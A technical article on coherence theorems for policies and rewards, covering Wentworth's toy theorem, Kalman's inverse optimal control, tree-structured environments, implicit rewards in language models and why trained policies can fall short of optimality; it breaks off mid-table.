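Lotteries can produce conflicts even if the policy never faces the same choice twice. Suppose that in one state the policy can move to $x$ or $y$, and it moves to $x$. In another state, one action leads to $x$ or $z$ with equal probability and the other to $y$ or $z$ with equal probability, and the policy takes the second. The first choice requires $V(x) \ge V(y)$. The second requires $\tfrac12 V(y) + \tfrac12 V(z) \ge \tfrac12 V(x) + \tfrac12 V(z)$, or $V(y) \ge V(x)$, so the two values must be equal.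 Turner compares his theorem to that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who derived a utility function from consistent preferences over lotteries. All these conditions are linear inequalities in the values, so they can be checked with a linear program.

### The toy coherence theorem

A final-outcome reward leaves out even the reward for passing through a state. In August 2024, johnswentworth (the name under which John Wentworth posts) published a theorem about this case, written with David Lorell. Transitions are deterministic, the process ends at a fixed time $T$, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state. The only reward is the worth $w(s)$ of the final state $s$. Working backward from the end, the best achievable value is

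$$V(s,T) = w(s), \qquad V(s,t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s',t+1).$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation with no immediate reward, no discounting and a separate value function for each time step.

According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same worth, and these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent revealed preferences connect all the final states. One example is enough to prove the first part. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is to always stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, each state must be at least as good as all the others, so they are all equally good.

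For the general proof, let $F(s,t)$ be the final state that the policy reaches from state $s$ at time $t$. The policy is optimal if and only if

$$w(F(s,t)) \ge w(F(s',t+1))$$

for every state $s$, every time $t$ before the end, and every state $s'$ that the process can reach from $s$ in one step. If the inequality fails somewhere, moving to $s'$ and then following the policy gives a better outcome, so the policy is not optimal. If it holds everywhere, we can work backward. At the last decision, the inequality means that the policy moves to the best available final state. Now suppose that the policy is optimal from time $t+1$ onward. Then $w(F(s',t+1))$ equals $V(s',t+1)$, so the inequality at time $t$ means that the policy achieves the best of these values, and it is optimal from time $t$ as well.

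Each inequality compares two final states. We can draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ whenever $x$ must be worth at least as much as $y$. If a path of arrows leads from $x$ to $y$ and another leads back, $x$ and $y$ must be worth the same. If such paths connect every pair of final states, all final states must be worth the same and only the trivial case remains.

Otherwise, we group final states that are connected by paths in both directions, which gives at least two groups. Arrows between groups can't form a loop, because the groups in a loop would have been a single group. We can therefore list the groups so that every arrow between groups points down the list, and give higher groups a larger worth. These worths satisfy every inequality, so the policy is optimal for an outcome reward that is not uniform.

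A commenter on the post objected that coherence theorems usually derive utilities from preferences, whereas this one assumes utilities over outcomes. The first half of the proof does assume them, but the second half constructs them from the policy's choices alone.

### Reversals and cycles

Wentworth's own proof starts with reversals. In a reversal, two states both have $A$ and $B$ as possible next states at time $t$, and the policy chooses $A$ from one and $B$ from the other. The first choice requires $V(A,t) \ge V(B,t)$ and the second requires the opposite, so the two values are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from $A$ and from $B$ must therefore have equal worth. Reversals can also form a chain. If one makes $x$ and $y$ equal and another makes $y$ and $z$ equal, all three are equal.

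Reversals alone are not enough, as an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows. A system exchanges a cookie for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie. It also exchanges a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Under strict consistency, the carrot must be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza, which is impossible. Under weak consistency, each food must only be worth at least as much as the one given up for it, so all three must be worth the same.

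No reversal occurs here, because the system faces each pair of foods only once. If only reversals counted as inconsistent, each food would be in its own group and the arrows between the groups would form a loop, so no ordering would work. The theorem is correct only if "inconsistent" includes cycles of any length, as it does in the last step of Wentworth's proof.

Suppose we add soup to the example. The system can exchange soup for a cookie but chooses not to, and it cannot get soup from any other food. The only new inequality is that soup is worth at least as much as the cookie. If soup is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the policy is optimal, even though its other choices form a cycle. A cycle therefore forces only the outcomes it connects to have equal worth, and a non-trivial value function can still exist if there are outcomes outside the cycle.

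Wentworth calls the worths trivial only when they are uniform, which is a narrower condition than every available action being equally good. For example, if an environment has two separate regions, we can give every final state a worth of 1 in one region and 0 in the other. These worths are not uniform, but no action affects the worth of the final state. The two definitions agree when every state can reach every other in one step.

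Wentworth notes that the theorem also extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. If the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ at each choice, a reversal between two states means their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The bound is looser for cycles. In the example with three foods, the cookie could be worth $2\varepsilon$, the carrot $\varepsilon$ and the pizza 0, because the first two exchanges each lose exactly $\varepsilon$ and the third gains $2\varepsilon$. A cycle of 100 outcomes allows a difference of $99\varepsilon$, so a long cycle of small mistakes is weak evidence against a policy.

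With random transitions, the inequalities involve averages of worths, so the sizes of the outcomes' worths matter as well as their order. Wentworth says the proof fails completely if the policy can't observe the current state, because it then makes no sense to give values to the earlier states.

### Which step matters

In the two-state example, the process can reach either state at every step, so every state before the end has the same value, the larger of $w(0)$ and $w(1)$, and all decisions except the last are ties. "Swap" fails only because of its last step, where it goes from state 0 to state 1 and from state 1 to state 0. A policy that swaps until the last step and then always goes to state 1 is optimal whenever $w(1) \ge w(0)$.

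The earlier swaps are also reversals, but they don't affect the outcome because both paths end in state 1. With a final-outcome reward, detours do not reduce the reward as long as the process arrives in time. Strict consistency is too demanding here because it requires a policy to randomise at every tie. If there are two or more steps, no deterministic policy can be strictly consistent with any worths.

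Wentworth compares the theorem to a fact about electric fields. Some arrangement of charges can produce any given electric field, but in a region without charges, the field must satisfy much stricter equations. Rewards correspond to the charges, and the theorem applies to the stretch of time without rewards.

### What "zero payoff" has to mean

In the comments under *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, someone replying to Wentworth accepted his example, "swap", and suggested drawing a boundary around part of the environment and rewarding only actions that leave it. They gave two ways to do this, which they called equivalent for deterministic policies: making some states terminal and rewarding only those, or rewarding only self-loops.

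These formulations give different answers. The thread contains no worked cases, but the two-state example is small enough to calculate them by hand.

With no payoff, no discounting and no time index, the Bellman equation is $V(s) = \max V(s')$. Each state can reach both states, so $V(0)$ and $V(1)$ both equal the larger of the two. Whatever the policy, only trivial (constant) value functions satisfy the equation, so even "always go to 1" fails if we require a non-trivial one. The same happens in any environment where every state can eventually reach every other. Adding a time index solves the problem, as in the toy coherence theorem, because the values at the final time can then differ.

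Discounting also solves it, provided that some reward is nonzero. (If every reward is zero, the only solution is zero everywhere.) For example, let the reward be 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Then $V(1) = 1 + \tfrac12 V(1) = 2$ and $V(0) = \tfrac12 V(1) = 1$, so "always go to 1" is the only optimal policy.

The reply was right that self-loops and terminal states are equivalent here. A deterministic policy that takes a self-loop once will take it forever, so a reward of $r$ on the loop has the same value as ending the process with a single payment of $r/(1-\gamma)$. But without discounting, terminal payments do not rule out "swap". Suppose we replace staying with an exit that gives a payment of 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Both states have the value 1, since the process can always reach the better exit. Moving from state 1 to state 0 therefore has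 the same value as exiting from state 1, and "swap" always takes an action with the highest value, even though it never exits to collect the payment. With $\gamma = 0.5$, exiting from state 1 is worth 1 and moving to state 0 is worth only 1/4, so "swap" no longer always takes an action with the highest value.

The sign of the reward matters too. Proposition 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a reward that makes "swap" the only optimal policy. It is −1 on both self-loops and 0 for moving, so it is non-zero only on self-loops. Wentworth's own example is therefore optimal for a non-trivial reward of this kind, unless rewards on self-loops have to be non-negative. If they do, "swap" is optimal only in the trivial case where both are 0, because it never receives any reward. State-only rewards don't need this condition, since adding the same number to the reward of every state changes no choices,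 whereas adding a positive number to the self-loops alone makes staying more attractive than before.

Even with non-negative rewards, "stay" passes this test but fails the others. If both self-loops have a reward of 1, staying is worth 2 in either state. Moving is worth only 1, since it delays the reward by one step.

The table shows which policies are weakly consistent with a non-trivial value function in each case.

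| Where the reward may be non-zero | Always go to 0 | Always go to 1 | Stay | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state and action | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| States only | yes | yes | no | no |
| Final state at a fixed time | yes | yes | no | no |
| Self-loops, any sign, discounted | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-loops, non-negative, discounted | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nowhere, with no discounting or time index | no | no | no | no |

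The reply also proposed a test for policies that can reach several terminal states. The policy should always take the shortest path to the terminal state it reaches. For each pair of terminal states, there should be some number $k$ such that the policy goes to one of them unless the path to the other is at least $k$ steps shorter. These pairwise preferences should also give a ranking of all the terminal states.

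This fits positive, discounted payments. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and payments of 4 and 1, the smaller payment is better only if it arrives more than two steps sooner. With negative payments, the first condition should be reversed, because discounting makes a later loss smaller and the best policy delays it as long as possible.

A ranking is also not sufficient. Suppose a policy chooses $x$ over $y$ even when $y$ is one step closer, and $y$ over $z$ even when $z$ is one step closer, but chooses $z$ over $x$ when $z$ is one step closer. Each pair has a suitable $k$, and the ranking is $x$, $y$, $z$. But with $\gamma = 0.5$, the first two choices require the reward at $x$ to be at least four times the reward at $z$, while the third requires it to be at most twice as large. No positive rewards satisfy both conditions, so the thresholds for different pairs must also be consistent with one another.

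### Kalman's question about controllers

Control engineers met the same problem with continuous states. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the simplest case, the state is a single number $x$ that changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = ax + bu,$$

where $u$ is the control and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Without control, $x$ grows exponentially. The controller $u = -kx$ changes the rate to $(a - kb)x$, so it brings $x$ back to zero if and only if $kb > a$. We can ask whether it minimises a total cost of the form

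$$\int_0^\infty (q x^2 + r u^2)\,dt, \qquad q \ge 0,\; r > 0,$$

among all controls that bring $x$ to zero. The first term penalises distance from zero and the second penalises effort.

Let the lowest achievable cost from $x$ be $px^2$. Over a very short time, the Bellman optimality equation becomes

$$0 = \min_u \big[\,q x^2 + r u^2 + 2px(ax + bu)\,\big],$$

where the last term is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. The expression is smallest at $u = -(bp/r)x$, so the controller can be optimal only if $k = bp/r$. Substituting this control into the equation gives the scalar Riccati equation,

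$$q + 2ap - \frac{b^2p^2}{r} = 0.$$

Since $p = rk/b$, it follows that

$$q = \frac{rk}{b}\,(kb - 2a).$$

The factor in front is positive, so $q$ is non-negative if and only if $kb \ge 2a$. Every controller with $kb$ between $a$ and $2a$ brings the state to zero, but none is optimal for a cost of this form.

For example, let $a = b = r = 1$ and $k = 1.5$. Then $p = 1.5$ and $q = 2.25 - 3 = -0.75$, so the cost would have to reward the system for being far from zero. A direct comparison shows why no non-negative cost works. Starting from $x = 1$, the controller gives $x = e^{-t/2}$, and the integrals of $x^2$ and $u^2$ can be computed for this and for other values of $k$:

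| $k$ | Total squared distance | Total squared effort | $q$ when $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The controller with $k = 2$ keeps the state closer to zero than the one with $k = 1.5$ and uses less effort, so it has a lower cost for every allowed choice of $q$ and $r$. Reacting too weakly in an unstable system makes the deviation last longer and take more total effort to correct.

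At $k = 2$ the cost of distance is zero, and the controller returns the state to zero with the least possible effort. This is optimal only because the control has to bring $x$ to zero; otherwise, doing nothing would have zero cost. The Riccati equation has a second solution, $p = 0$, for the policy of doing nothing. There is no discounting to rule it out, just as there is none in the evaluation equation at $\gamma = 1$, which can also have more than one solution.

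The result also depends on excluding costs that multiply $x$ and $u$ together. The controller with $k = 1.5$ is optimal for the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, because this cost is never negative and the controller keeps it at zero at all times. Like the reward in Proposition 3, this cost penalises any departure from the controller's own actions.

Kalman's general condition covers systems with several state variables and a single control. For a stabilising controller $u = -kx$, where $k$ is now a row of numbers, $A$ a matrix and $b$ a column, it requires

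$$\big|\,1 + k(i\omega I - A)^{-1}b\,\big| \ge 1$$

at every frequency $\omega$. With one state variable, the square of the left-hand side is $\big(\omega^2 + (kb-a)^2\big)/(\omega^2 + a^2)$. This is at least 1 exactly when $kb - a \ge a$, which is again the condition $kb \ge 2a$.

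## In which environments does the stricter condition rule nothing out?

Limiting the reward to states or final outcomes rules out no deterministic policy if the environment is a tree, in which every state has at most one predecessor and each action always leads to the same next state. A reversal needs two states that offer the same pair of next states, but no two states in a tree share a next state. Longer cycles, such as the exchange of cookie, carrot and pizza, also need states with more than one predecessor. The same holds for a forest, which is a collection of separate trees.

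Comments under both 2024 posts raised this as an objection. One, under the toy coherence theorem, noted that a tree has at most one path from the start to any end state, so we can explain any path as the best way to reach its end state. Wentworth replied that this was technically correct.

### Why every deterministic policy passes in a tree

Given a finite tree and any deterministic policy, let the reward at each leaf be minus the number of departures from the policy on the path to it, and let all other rewards be zero. From a node reached after $d$ departures, following the policy leads to a reward of $-d$. Any other path from that node contains at least one more departure, so its reward is at most $-d-1$. The policy is therefore the only optimal one from every node, including nodes it would never reach.

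Even "swap" passes this test if we turn the two-state example into a tree. Let the process start in state 0 and end after two steps, and let each node record every state visited so far. An asterisk marks the choices that "swap" makes:

```
0
├── 00
│   ├── 000     worth −2
│   └── 001 *   worth −1
└── 01 *
    ├── 010 *   worth  0
    └── 011     worth −1
```

At node 00, "swap" chooses −1 over −2. At node 01 it chooses 0 over −1, and at the start it chooses a branch worth 0 over one worth −1. The choices at 00 and 01 conflicted in the original environment because 000 and 010 were the same final state, and so were 001 and 011. In the tree these are four separate outcomes, so the choices no longer conflict.

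If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and the end points are at different depths, we can divide each end point's worth by $\gamma$ raised to the power of that end point's depth. This cancels the discounting, and the proof works as before.

The condition is even easier to satisfy in a tree when rewards depend only on the state, and the tree can be infinite. We can give each state the value 1 if the policy would choose it from its predecessor, and 0 otherwise. The policy then always moves to the next state with the highest value, which is all the condition requires in this case.

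Both constructions work because only one path leads to each state in a tree. We can therefore move a reward for an action to the state that the action leads to, or add up the rewards along a path and give the total at the end. The restricted classes of reward can then fit any policy, just as the free reward can.

The result may not hold when transitions are random, although one commenter suspected that it would. Suppose one action leads to $x$, a second leads to $y$, and a third leads to either with equal probability. A policy that takes the third action is optimal only if $x$ and $y$ are equally good, even if nothing else in the tree leads to them.

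The graded measure of coherence from *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* doesn't always distinguish between policies either. Suppose the worths of the four end points above are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The tree has three decision points, so it has eight deterministic policies. Exchanging branches can turn any of these policies into any other without changing the distribution of the worths, so each policy is optimal with probability 1/8. This is also its probability under a uniform draw of policies, so all eight get the same score. If some branches contain more end points than others, the scores differ, but only because the best of many random worths is likely to be higher than the best of a few.

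### How much "empty space" the theorem needs

Another commenter asked johnswentworth whether the theorem would still hold if the reward also depended on the state at some intermediate time. Copying that state into all later states would make the reward depend only on the final state again. Wentworth answered that the theorem could be extended this way, and to sparse rewards more generally. But the theorem is substantive only when there is a lot of "empty space" where the incremental reward is zero.

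The commenter then gave an example with two prize rooms, in which the policy sends the agent to room A if it came in by the front door and to room B if it came in by the side door. If the state records only the room, the policy is inconsistent. If the state also records the door, adding a bonus of 3 for histories in which the agent went straight ahead makes the policy optimal. The commenter concluded that paths never merge if the nodes contain their own history, and Wentworth agreed.

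Empty space is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The tree for "swap" has as much empty space as an environment can have, with no rewards before the end, but every deterministic policy satisfies the stricter condition. The theorem also requires paths that separate and meet again inside the empty space.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, an action appends one token, and the process ends with an end-of-text token. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the environment is a tree for each prompt. A commenter on the coherence measure concluded that every language model is coherent in this environment, and called this unsatisfying.

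The proof above covers deterministic policies, such as a model that always writes the most probable token. But models usually sample tokens at random, and every token has a nonzero probability. Under ordinary optimality, a policy that samples this way is optimal only if all the texts it can write are equally good, which is the trivial case.

The policy does fit a non-trivial reward if the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. This objective is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy should maximise the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution,

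$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They wanted to avoid training a separate reward model. In their model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. They could then fit the policy directly to the recorded choices.

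By the same formula, any policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward, provided that $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give every text positive probability. If the reward is $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $\pi$, which sums to 1, so the optimal policy is $\pi$. This holds even if the model's parameters are random.

For example, suppose that at each step the policy in the tree above swaps with probability 0.9 and the reference swaps with probability 0.5, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference then gives each end point a probability of 0.25.

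| End point | Departures from "swap" | Policy's probability | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.176 |
| 001 | 1 | 0.09 | −1.022 |
| 011 | 1 | 0.09 | −1.022 |
| 000 | 2 | 0.01 | −3.219 |

Each departure lowers the reward by 2.197, the natural logarithm of 9. This reward is the same as the one in the proof, which counts departures, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The reward also depends on the reference, and would be 0 for every end point if the reference were the policy itself.

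The 2024 paper extends the result from whole answers to single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, token-level rewards and optimal soft action-value functions correspond one to one. The process has no discounting, but it ends, so we can calculate the values backward from the last token. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula that gives a soft-optimal policy. Its logits are therefore the optimal soft action values for some reward, though Rafailov and colleagues warn that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

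The soft Bellman construction already gave such a reward for any environment. Because this environment is a tree, we can also give the whole reward at the end. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token rewards $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ add up to the reward for the whole text. If different routes led to the same end state, this sum could depend on the route as well as the end state.

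### Rewards read out of trained models

Every model has an implied reward, so only experiments can show whether that reward resembles what people wanted. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary, they changed a salary offer of 38,000 dollars to 250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards singled out the two errors and changed little elsewhere, although people had judged only whole summaries in the training data.

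They also used beam search, which keeps several probable partial texts at once and so finds texts with a higher total probability than ordinary sampling does. In their derivation, this is equivalent to searching for texts with a high reward, where the reward includes closeness to the reference model. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial texts raised the win rate against the summary human raters preferred by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, so maximising the implied reward improved quality only up to a point.

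Later work derives rewards from models not trained on preferences. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates the result that a language model is an optimal soft action-value function for some reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that ordinary next-token training has the same solutions as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and uses the soft Bellman equation to calculate a reward from the logits. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes similar results from 2025 and notes the important assumption that the training texts are near-optimal demonstrations. Without this assumption, the calculation still produces a reward, but there is no reason to think the writers were pursuing it.

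The rewards of single tokens are also partly arbitrary, because the value function can still be chosen freely. Adding the same number to all the logits after some partial text changes these rewards, but not the probabilities or the total reward for the text. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) uses the difference between each logit and the average logit in the same state, which such shifts don't change.

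A high implied reward for correct answers doesn't mean that the model gives correct answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the implied reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of pairs, but the model never produced a correct route when it had to write one itself. The implied reward depends only on how an answer's probability compares with its probability under the reference model, so a correct route can have a higher reward than an incorrect one and still be extremely improbable.

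All these results depend on choosing the reward to fit the policy. If the goal is fixed in advance, a policy can fail in a tree just as it can in any other environment. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study policies that come from asking a sequence model for the actions that usually precede a given goal. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions makes it less incoherent and raises its return.

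### Letting paths merge again

The stricter condition rules out some policies if the reward depends on something that several texts can produce. Suppose a language model controls a computer and can edit and rename a file in either order. The transcripts differ, but the folder ends up the same. If only the folder's final contents count, and the same steps remain possible afterward, the best achievable outcome is the same in both cases. Now suppose the model publishes the file after one order and deletes it after the other. Both actions were available in both cases, so the condition allows this only if publishing and deleting are equally good.

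Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an environment with this structure in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compare a language model's moves toward a goal in a two-dimensional grid with those of optimal policies. Going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right, but the two routes produce different transcripts, so the transcripts form a tree.

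If the computer logs every command and the log counts as part of the external state, each sequence of commands again has its own final state. A commenter under the toy coherence theorem considered a similar ledger of past events. If the agent can tamper with the ledger, different histories can still lead to the same final ledger. If nobody can alter it, the commenter thought, a preference about the final ledger is really a preference about the whole path.

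The commenter extended this to physics. The exact laws are reversible, so in principle one could work out whether someone told a lie today from the position and speed of every air molecule in 2050. A preference for never lying could then count as a preference about the state of the world in 2050. Wentworth answered that the theorem assumes an agent that can observe the entire state, which no real agent can do at that level of detail. For a real agent, someone therefore has to choose a coarser description of the world, in which different histories can lead to the same state.

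Sometimes the environment provides this description. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues test language models in games, logic puzzles and navigation, where a known finite-state machine determines what can happen next. Their measures draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which treats two sequences as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. Two sets of directions that end at the same street corner therefore lead to the same state, regardless of how an analyst would classify them.

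For ordinary text, one might group answers by meaning and treat each group as one outcome. With a penalty for departing from a reference model, a policy is then optimal for some reward that depends only on the group exactly when $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is constant within each group. If all answers in a group have the same reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives them the same ratio. Conversely, if the ratio is constant within each group, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is such a reward. Training may therefore move probability between groups, but it must preserve the reference model's proportions within each group. The policy that swaps with probability 0.9 fails this condition if the reward may depend only on the last state, because 000 and 010 both end in state 0 but have ratios of 0.04 and 3.24.

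Razin and colleagues showed how badly a trained model can fail the stricter condition when answers are grouped by meaning. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree. They trained four small language models to prefer agreement, using the implied reward. For the original answers, this reward ranked agreement above disagreement every time, but for paraphrases of them it did so only about 2% of the time. If the reward depended only on whether an answer agreed, it would have ranked the paraphrases the same way as the originals.

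Separate reward models, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer, got every paraphrase right. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the way training changes the implied reward. Raising the probability of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning if the two have different words. In a larger test with six models, paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish also hurt the implied rewards more. On new subjects such as mathematics and code, however, implied rewards did as well as the separate models or better. (*AgentRM* (2025) found that separate reward models worked best on agent tasks.)

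The disadvantage of grouping by meaning is that whoever chooses the groups also decides which policies pass. Suppose that a reference model gives four answers to a yes-or-no question, and that two policies come from further training:

| Answer | Reference | Policy 1 | Ratio | Policy 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| "Yes, it is." | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
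| "No." | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| "No, it isn't." | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.7 |

If we group the answers by meaning, Policy 1 passes and Policy 2 fails. With $\beta = 1$, Policy 1 is optimal for a reward of 0.47 for "yes" and −0.92 for "no". If we group them by length, Policy 1 fails and Policy 2 passes, with a reward of 0.18 for short answers and −0.36 for long ones. An analyst who regards length as irrelevant would find Policy 2 inconsistent, although it consistently favours short answers. If each answer is its own group, every policy that gives all four answers positive probability passes. If all four answers form a single group, only the reference model passes.

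## Is a trained policy consistent with the reward it was trained on?

A trained policy is sometimes consistent with the reward it was trained on. Until now we could choose the reward to fit the policy, but in training someone fixes the reward first, and then only optimal policies are consistent with the solution of the Bellman optimality equation. Several algorithms provably find an optimal policy if they store a separate number for every state and action. Larger systems use neural networks and don't meet the conditions of these proofs, so their policies can be inconsistent with the solution for several reasons.

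### When training provably works

Value iteration, used to compute $V^*$ in the first section, ends by taking the greedy policy, which chooses the action with the highest computed value. In the two-state example, the greedy policy after one step of value iteration is already the optimal one, "always go to 1", although both values are still too low by 1. A policy can therefore be consistent with $V^*$ even when the values that produced it don't satisfy the Bellman equation.

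*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the loss from such errors. The bound is used for the paper's own algorithm, but the proof works for any stored action values. If the values violate the optimality equation by at most $\delta$, the greedy policy's action values are at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimal ones, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the bound allows a large loss even if the violation is small. For example, it allows a loss of 2 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

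Policy iteration repeatedly computes the value function of the current policy, then switches to the policy that is greedy for those values. If it starts from "swap", whose values are 2/3 and 4/3, it switches to "always go to 1" in the first round and changes nothing in the second. Each switch raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the process must stop, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. It stops only when no action is better than the policy's own, which is what the optimality equation requires.

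Q-learning needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes one stored number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

When the bracket averages zero for every state and action, $Q$ satisfies the optimality equation. Q-learning converges to this $Q$ if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate (the step sizes must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number). Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, point out that this guarantee holds only when the program lists every state-action pair explicitly. It also applies only to the final greedy policy. The policy that collects the data has to keep trying inferior actions, so it isn't optimal.

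Deep reinforcement learning still uses the Bellman equation as a guide. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it replaces the table of values with a neural network, exact averages with samples, and known future values with the network's own estimates.

### Too little exploration

Suppose Q-learning starts with all stored values at zero in the two-state example, every run begins in state 0, and the program always takes the action with the highest stored value, choosing action 0 in a tie. The program then stays in state 0 forever, receives no reward and never changes a stored value. Training ends with the worst possible policy, "always go to 0".

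The stored zeros satisfy the optimality equation for both actions in state 0. They violate it only in state 1, where the reward is 1. The program never visits state 1, so checking the equation on the training data would find no violation.

Occasional random actions solve this case quickly, but they can be far too slow in longer tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) considers environments where only one sequence of actions leads to a reward. With $A$ actions and runs of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ sequences to try. The paper proves that for any algorithm, some deterministic environment requires at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps for a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. With 3 actions and 20 steps per run, that is about 35 billion steps.

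Real environments are usually easier. To measure how much easier, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic MDPs from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 grid worlds. They wrote a program that enumerated every state, so they could compute the optimal policies exactly. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. They then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million training steps in 95 of the 155 environments.

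PPO succeeded more often in environments where the greedy policy for the values of a completely random policy was already optimal. It succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments with this property (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In policy iteration, this property means that one improvement step from the random policy is enough to reach an optimal policy. The two-state example has the same property, since the random policy's values there are 1/2 and 3/2, which already favour state 1.

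Laidlaw and colleagues call a policy optimal if it has the highest possible return from the start state. Such a policy may still choose badly in states it never reaches, so the number of environments where PPO's policy satisfied the optimality equation in every state could be lower than 95. PPO might also have succeeded in some of the other 60 environments if it had trained for more than 5 million steps.

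Taking more random actions during training doesn't always help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method based on mutation and recombination, while the algorithm solves a simple test problem. In that study, a form of deep Q-learning made little progress because its policy hardly changed during training, and raising the share of random actions from 20% to 50% made almost no difference. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which studies the same task, attributes the problem to the agent's failure to find effective actions while it explores.

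Language models have the same difficulty with hard problems. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers and never produces one, all its answers get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. *POPE* (2026) reports an attempt to fix this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding randomness in the choice of tokens. The model's outputs became much more random, but it solved few additional problems, even with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

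*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) recommends choosing actions partly for what they let the agent learn later, even if they bring no immediate reward or information. Methods that do this with guarantees exist for problems small enough to represent in a table. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that these methods don't carry over directly to large state spaces, where deep reinforcement learning relies on heuristics.

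When training stops also matters. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how performance can rise, fall and recover during training, so the last policy may be worse than an earlier one from the same run.

### A network that cannot represent the greedy policy

Even with unlimited data, a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues show that in that case Q-learning may also fail to find the best policy the network can represent.

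The example has four states and no discounting. Repeating action $a_2$ leads from $s_1$ through $s_2$ and $s_3$ to $s_4$, where taking it again earns 2 and ends the run. Action $a_1$ ends the run from any state except $s_1$. In $s_1$, it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to $s_4$ instead of ending the run. The best policy takes $a_2$ in every state and earns 2.

The program computes its action values from only two adjustable numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

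| State and action | Formula | Best representable policy | Result of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
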